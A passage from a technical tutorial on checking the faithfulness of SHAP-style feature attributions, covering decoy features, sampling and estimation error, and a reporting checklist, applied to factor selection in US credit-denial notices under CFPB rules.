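An extra decoy column also needs a wrapper that accepts the column and discards it. If we instead add a column of random numbers to the training data and retrain, the new model may fit some of the noise, so a nonzero score for the column could be correct.

A decoy that copies an important feature is a harder test than a column of random numbers. Conditional SHAP gives an independent decoy a score of zero, but it would split the credit for x1 between x1 and a decoy that copies it.

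Decoys can't show when a method gives too little credit to a feature the model uses. Sarpong and Commey describe how to test for this in text classifiers by planting a known shortcut in the training data, confirming that the model uses it, and checking whether the attribution ranks it near the top.

Freezing every feature can still miss a faulty rule. Suppose a rule divides the output equally among the features that the model uses. At (1, 1, −1, 1), it gives x1, x2 and x3 a third each. This rule passes the first four checks and gives every frozen feature zero, but it scores x1 and x2 equally even though flipping x1 changes the output by 4 and flipping x2 changes it by 2.

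### Sampling error and estimation error

In practice we compute the checks on a sample of inputs, so even correct scores won't average exactly zero. The SHAP score of x1 is 2 or −2, which gives it a standard deviation of 2. Over 400 random inputs, its signed mean has a standard error of

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.1$$

A signed mean of 0.15 is no evidence of a fault, because chance alone produces a mean at least that far from zero about 13% of the time. In a check of 20 features, about one should be more than two standard errors from zero by chance.

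The background is usually a sample too, and this can matter more. With a finite background, the score of x1 is 2·(x1 − b̄), where b̄ is the average of x1 over the background rows. If there are 100 rows, b̄ is typically off by 0.1, which shifts every score of x1 by 0.2 in the same direction. Explaining more inputs doesn't help. The standard error of the signed mean is then

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22$$

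We can avoid both errors in this check by using the same rows as inputs and as background, because the signed mean of exact interventional SHAP is then zero.

Estimation error comes from computing each score approximately. Suppose the estimates have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. An ignored feature then has a mean absolute score of

$$0.05\,\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.04$$

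The decoy's mean absolute score doesn't shrink as we explain more inputs, because absolute values can't cancel. So we should compare a feature's mean absolute score with the decoy's, not with zero. Over 400 inputs, this comparison is quite sensitive. A feature whose true score is +0.03 on some inputs and −0.03 on the rest would have a mean absolute score of about 0.047, which is roughly three standard errors above the decoy's 0.040 if the noise is independent.

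The decoy's score can show how noisy the other scores are only if the estimator treats the decoy like the other features. KernelSHAP fits all the scores in one regression, so errors from interactions between other features can affect the decoy's score. Other estimators add one feature at a time and run the model before and after with the same background row. Because the model ignores the decoy, these estimators give it a score of exactly zero, however noisy the other scores are.

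Sometimes the noise is larger than the quantity we want to estimate. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates credit records and estimates how much information about default each part of a record adds to the rest. One of its methods compares a model fitted with that part to a model fitted without it. For instalment debt, this method's typical error was 0.15 in log odds, while assigning zero to every applicant would have had an error of 0.10. The method estimates information in the data rather than a model's dependence on a feature, but comparing its error with the error from assigning zero is just as useful for attributions.

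### An order for the checks

The order of the checks matters because some take little work and can only rule out an attribution, while the results of those that take more work mean little until we have decided what the scores should measure.

1. **Name the kind of dependence.** An auditor who asks whether a model uses a trait at all needs the null condition. An engineer who plans to change one input needs scores that predict the effect of that change.
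2. **Fix the features and the background.** Group columns that can't vary separately, choose the comparison population, and keep both the same throughout.
3. **Run the cheap checks.** These are the signed mean, completeness, decoys or frozen features, and changed coefficients or weights. Use the signed mean only when the background matches the data, and completeness only for methods that promise it.
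4. **Change the inputs.** Make the changes named in step 1, singly and together, and compare the results with what the scores predict. Include all-zero scores as a baseline.
5. **Report the choices, results and errors.**

Sarpong and Commey call completeness a trivial check for methods that satisfy it by definition. The check can still catch a program that explains log odds when the user thinks it explains probabilities. But KernelSHAP forces its estimates to satisfy completeness, so the check can't show how noisy they are.

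For step 5, Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey proposes a checklist of ten items. Here it is for the correct SHAP scores:

| Item | Entry for the small model |
|---|---|
| Model and output | 2·x1 + x2·x3, raw output, one input at a time |
| Features and display | four separate features, signed scores |
| Baseline or background | all 16 inputs, equally weighted |
| Value function | interventional |
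| Path or sampling design | every set of features |
| Axioms | completeness and the null condition hold |
| Approximation and uncertainty | exact, no sampling |
| Sanity check | scores change with the coefficient of x1 |
| Faithfulness and stability | infidelity 0.5 for single flips, against 6 for all-zero scores; one flip changes a score by at most 4 |
| Known failure modes | x2 and x3 share the credit for their product, so their scores understate single flips |

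No item on the checklist directly covers what the scores are supposed to predict, so we should add that question from step 1. Without it, researchers could report any faithfulness metric, including one that tests a claim nobody intends to make.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model, but their completed list has gaps. They report no sampling error because the SHAP algorithm is exact. However, their background is 1,000 reference samples, and a random background of that size would still shift the scores of x1 in the small model by about 0.06. They also give an infidelity of 0.012 without a baseline, so we can't tell whether that is good, and they omit the stability metric that the checklist requires.

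It also treats income and debt-to-income ratio as separate features, although the ratio is calculated from income. Replacing only one of them can produce a combination of values that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this problem by treating credit limit, balance and utilization (the share of the limit in use) as one factor and replacing all three together.

### What a credit-denial notice claims

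US credit-denial notices are a good test of the procedure because the law settles some of the choices. The rules for these notices are written by a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Under its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. This is close to requiring a faithful attribution, which gives no credit to features the model ignores and omits none that it uses. Conditional SHAP can credit a factor outside the model, so it is a risky way to choose reasons.

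The lender must also disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, so accuracy takes priority over plausibility. The CFPB gives the age of a car as an example of such a reason.

A notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so calling a factor a "principal reason" is a weaker claim than giving it an attribution score. It means that the model used the factor and that it was among those that mattered most to the denial. To test this claim, we have to decide what to compare the applicant with and how to treat factors that act together.

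The CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on notices for decisions by complex algorithms in May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* page records. It amended the wider credit rules in 2026. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes, none to denial notices. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the notice requirements and the official interpretation they rely on remain in place.

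#### The comparison group

The CFPB accepts various methods for choosing reasons and gives two examples. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

In their November 2026 case study, Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing a denied applicant with a reference profile near the passing score. A denial notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and should help the applicant see where they fell short. They examine a Wells Fargo procedure that uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile. The procedure allows a reference near the passing score, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

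Even when a denied applicant is compared only with applicants who just passed, the choice of those applicants can change the leading reason for the denial. Burakov and Sudjianto, who also helped develop the Wells Fargo procedure, tested this on five simulated datasets, explaining 400 denials in each. They compared every denied applicant with 50 who had just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the denied applicant, as measured by the model's decision trees. Switching from random to similar applicants changed the leading reason for 32% of the denied applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the random group, changed it for only about 7%.

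Here are three of the six factors for one denied applicant, whom Sudjianto and Burakov chose as an extreme case:

| Factor | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total for all six factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their credit limit. The random group used the same share on average but had fewer missed payments. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments, but they used only 27% of their limits. Both sets of scores are complete, so we can't use completeness to choose between the groups.

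The CFPB's example supports using the random group, because it averages over everyone near the passing score instead of selecting people who resemble the applicant. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either CFPB example. It would be hard to argue that the similar group meets this standard if using it changes a third of the leading reasons, although a notice with several reasons might still list the same factors.

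A faithful reason can still mislead, as the score for the age of the credit file shows. This applicant's oldest account was over 24 years old, yet file age is the second-largest reason when the applicant is compared with the random group. The score is roughly right, because the simulated risk formula favours newer files when utilization is high, and the score from the true formula is 0.46. But a notice may just say "age of credit file", which most people would take to mean their history was too short.

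#### Factors that act together

The law does not settle how to rank factors that interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilization together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries:

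| Factor | Shapley score | Drop if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Suppose the applicant missed the cutoff by 3.5. Correcting either factor the notice named would not have led to approval, even though correcting either one it left out would have. If the utilization figure was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

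Ranking factors by single corrections isn't a general solution, because it assigns no importance to two factors when either one alone is enough to produce the output, as with the inputs of the OR function. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open.

A longer notice listing four reasons would help in their example, since it would cover all four factors. The CFPB doesn't set a fixed number, but advises that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The same problem could return in a model with more than four factors.

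A lender can at least find the cases where the choice matters. For each reference, six factors give 64 combinations of the applicant's values and the reference's, so testing every combination for 50 references takes at most 3,200 model runs. The lender can then compare the Shapley ranking with the effects of single and joint corrections, and review any denial where the two lead to different reasons.

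Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny a loan, and let them correct inaccuracies. This will give applicants another way to find errors, such as a wrong utilization figure that wasn't in the notice. But if all the figures were right, applicants couldn't tell from the data alone which one to improve.
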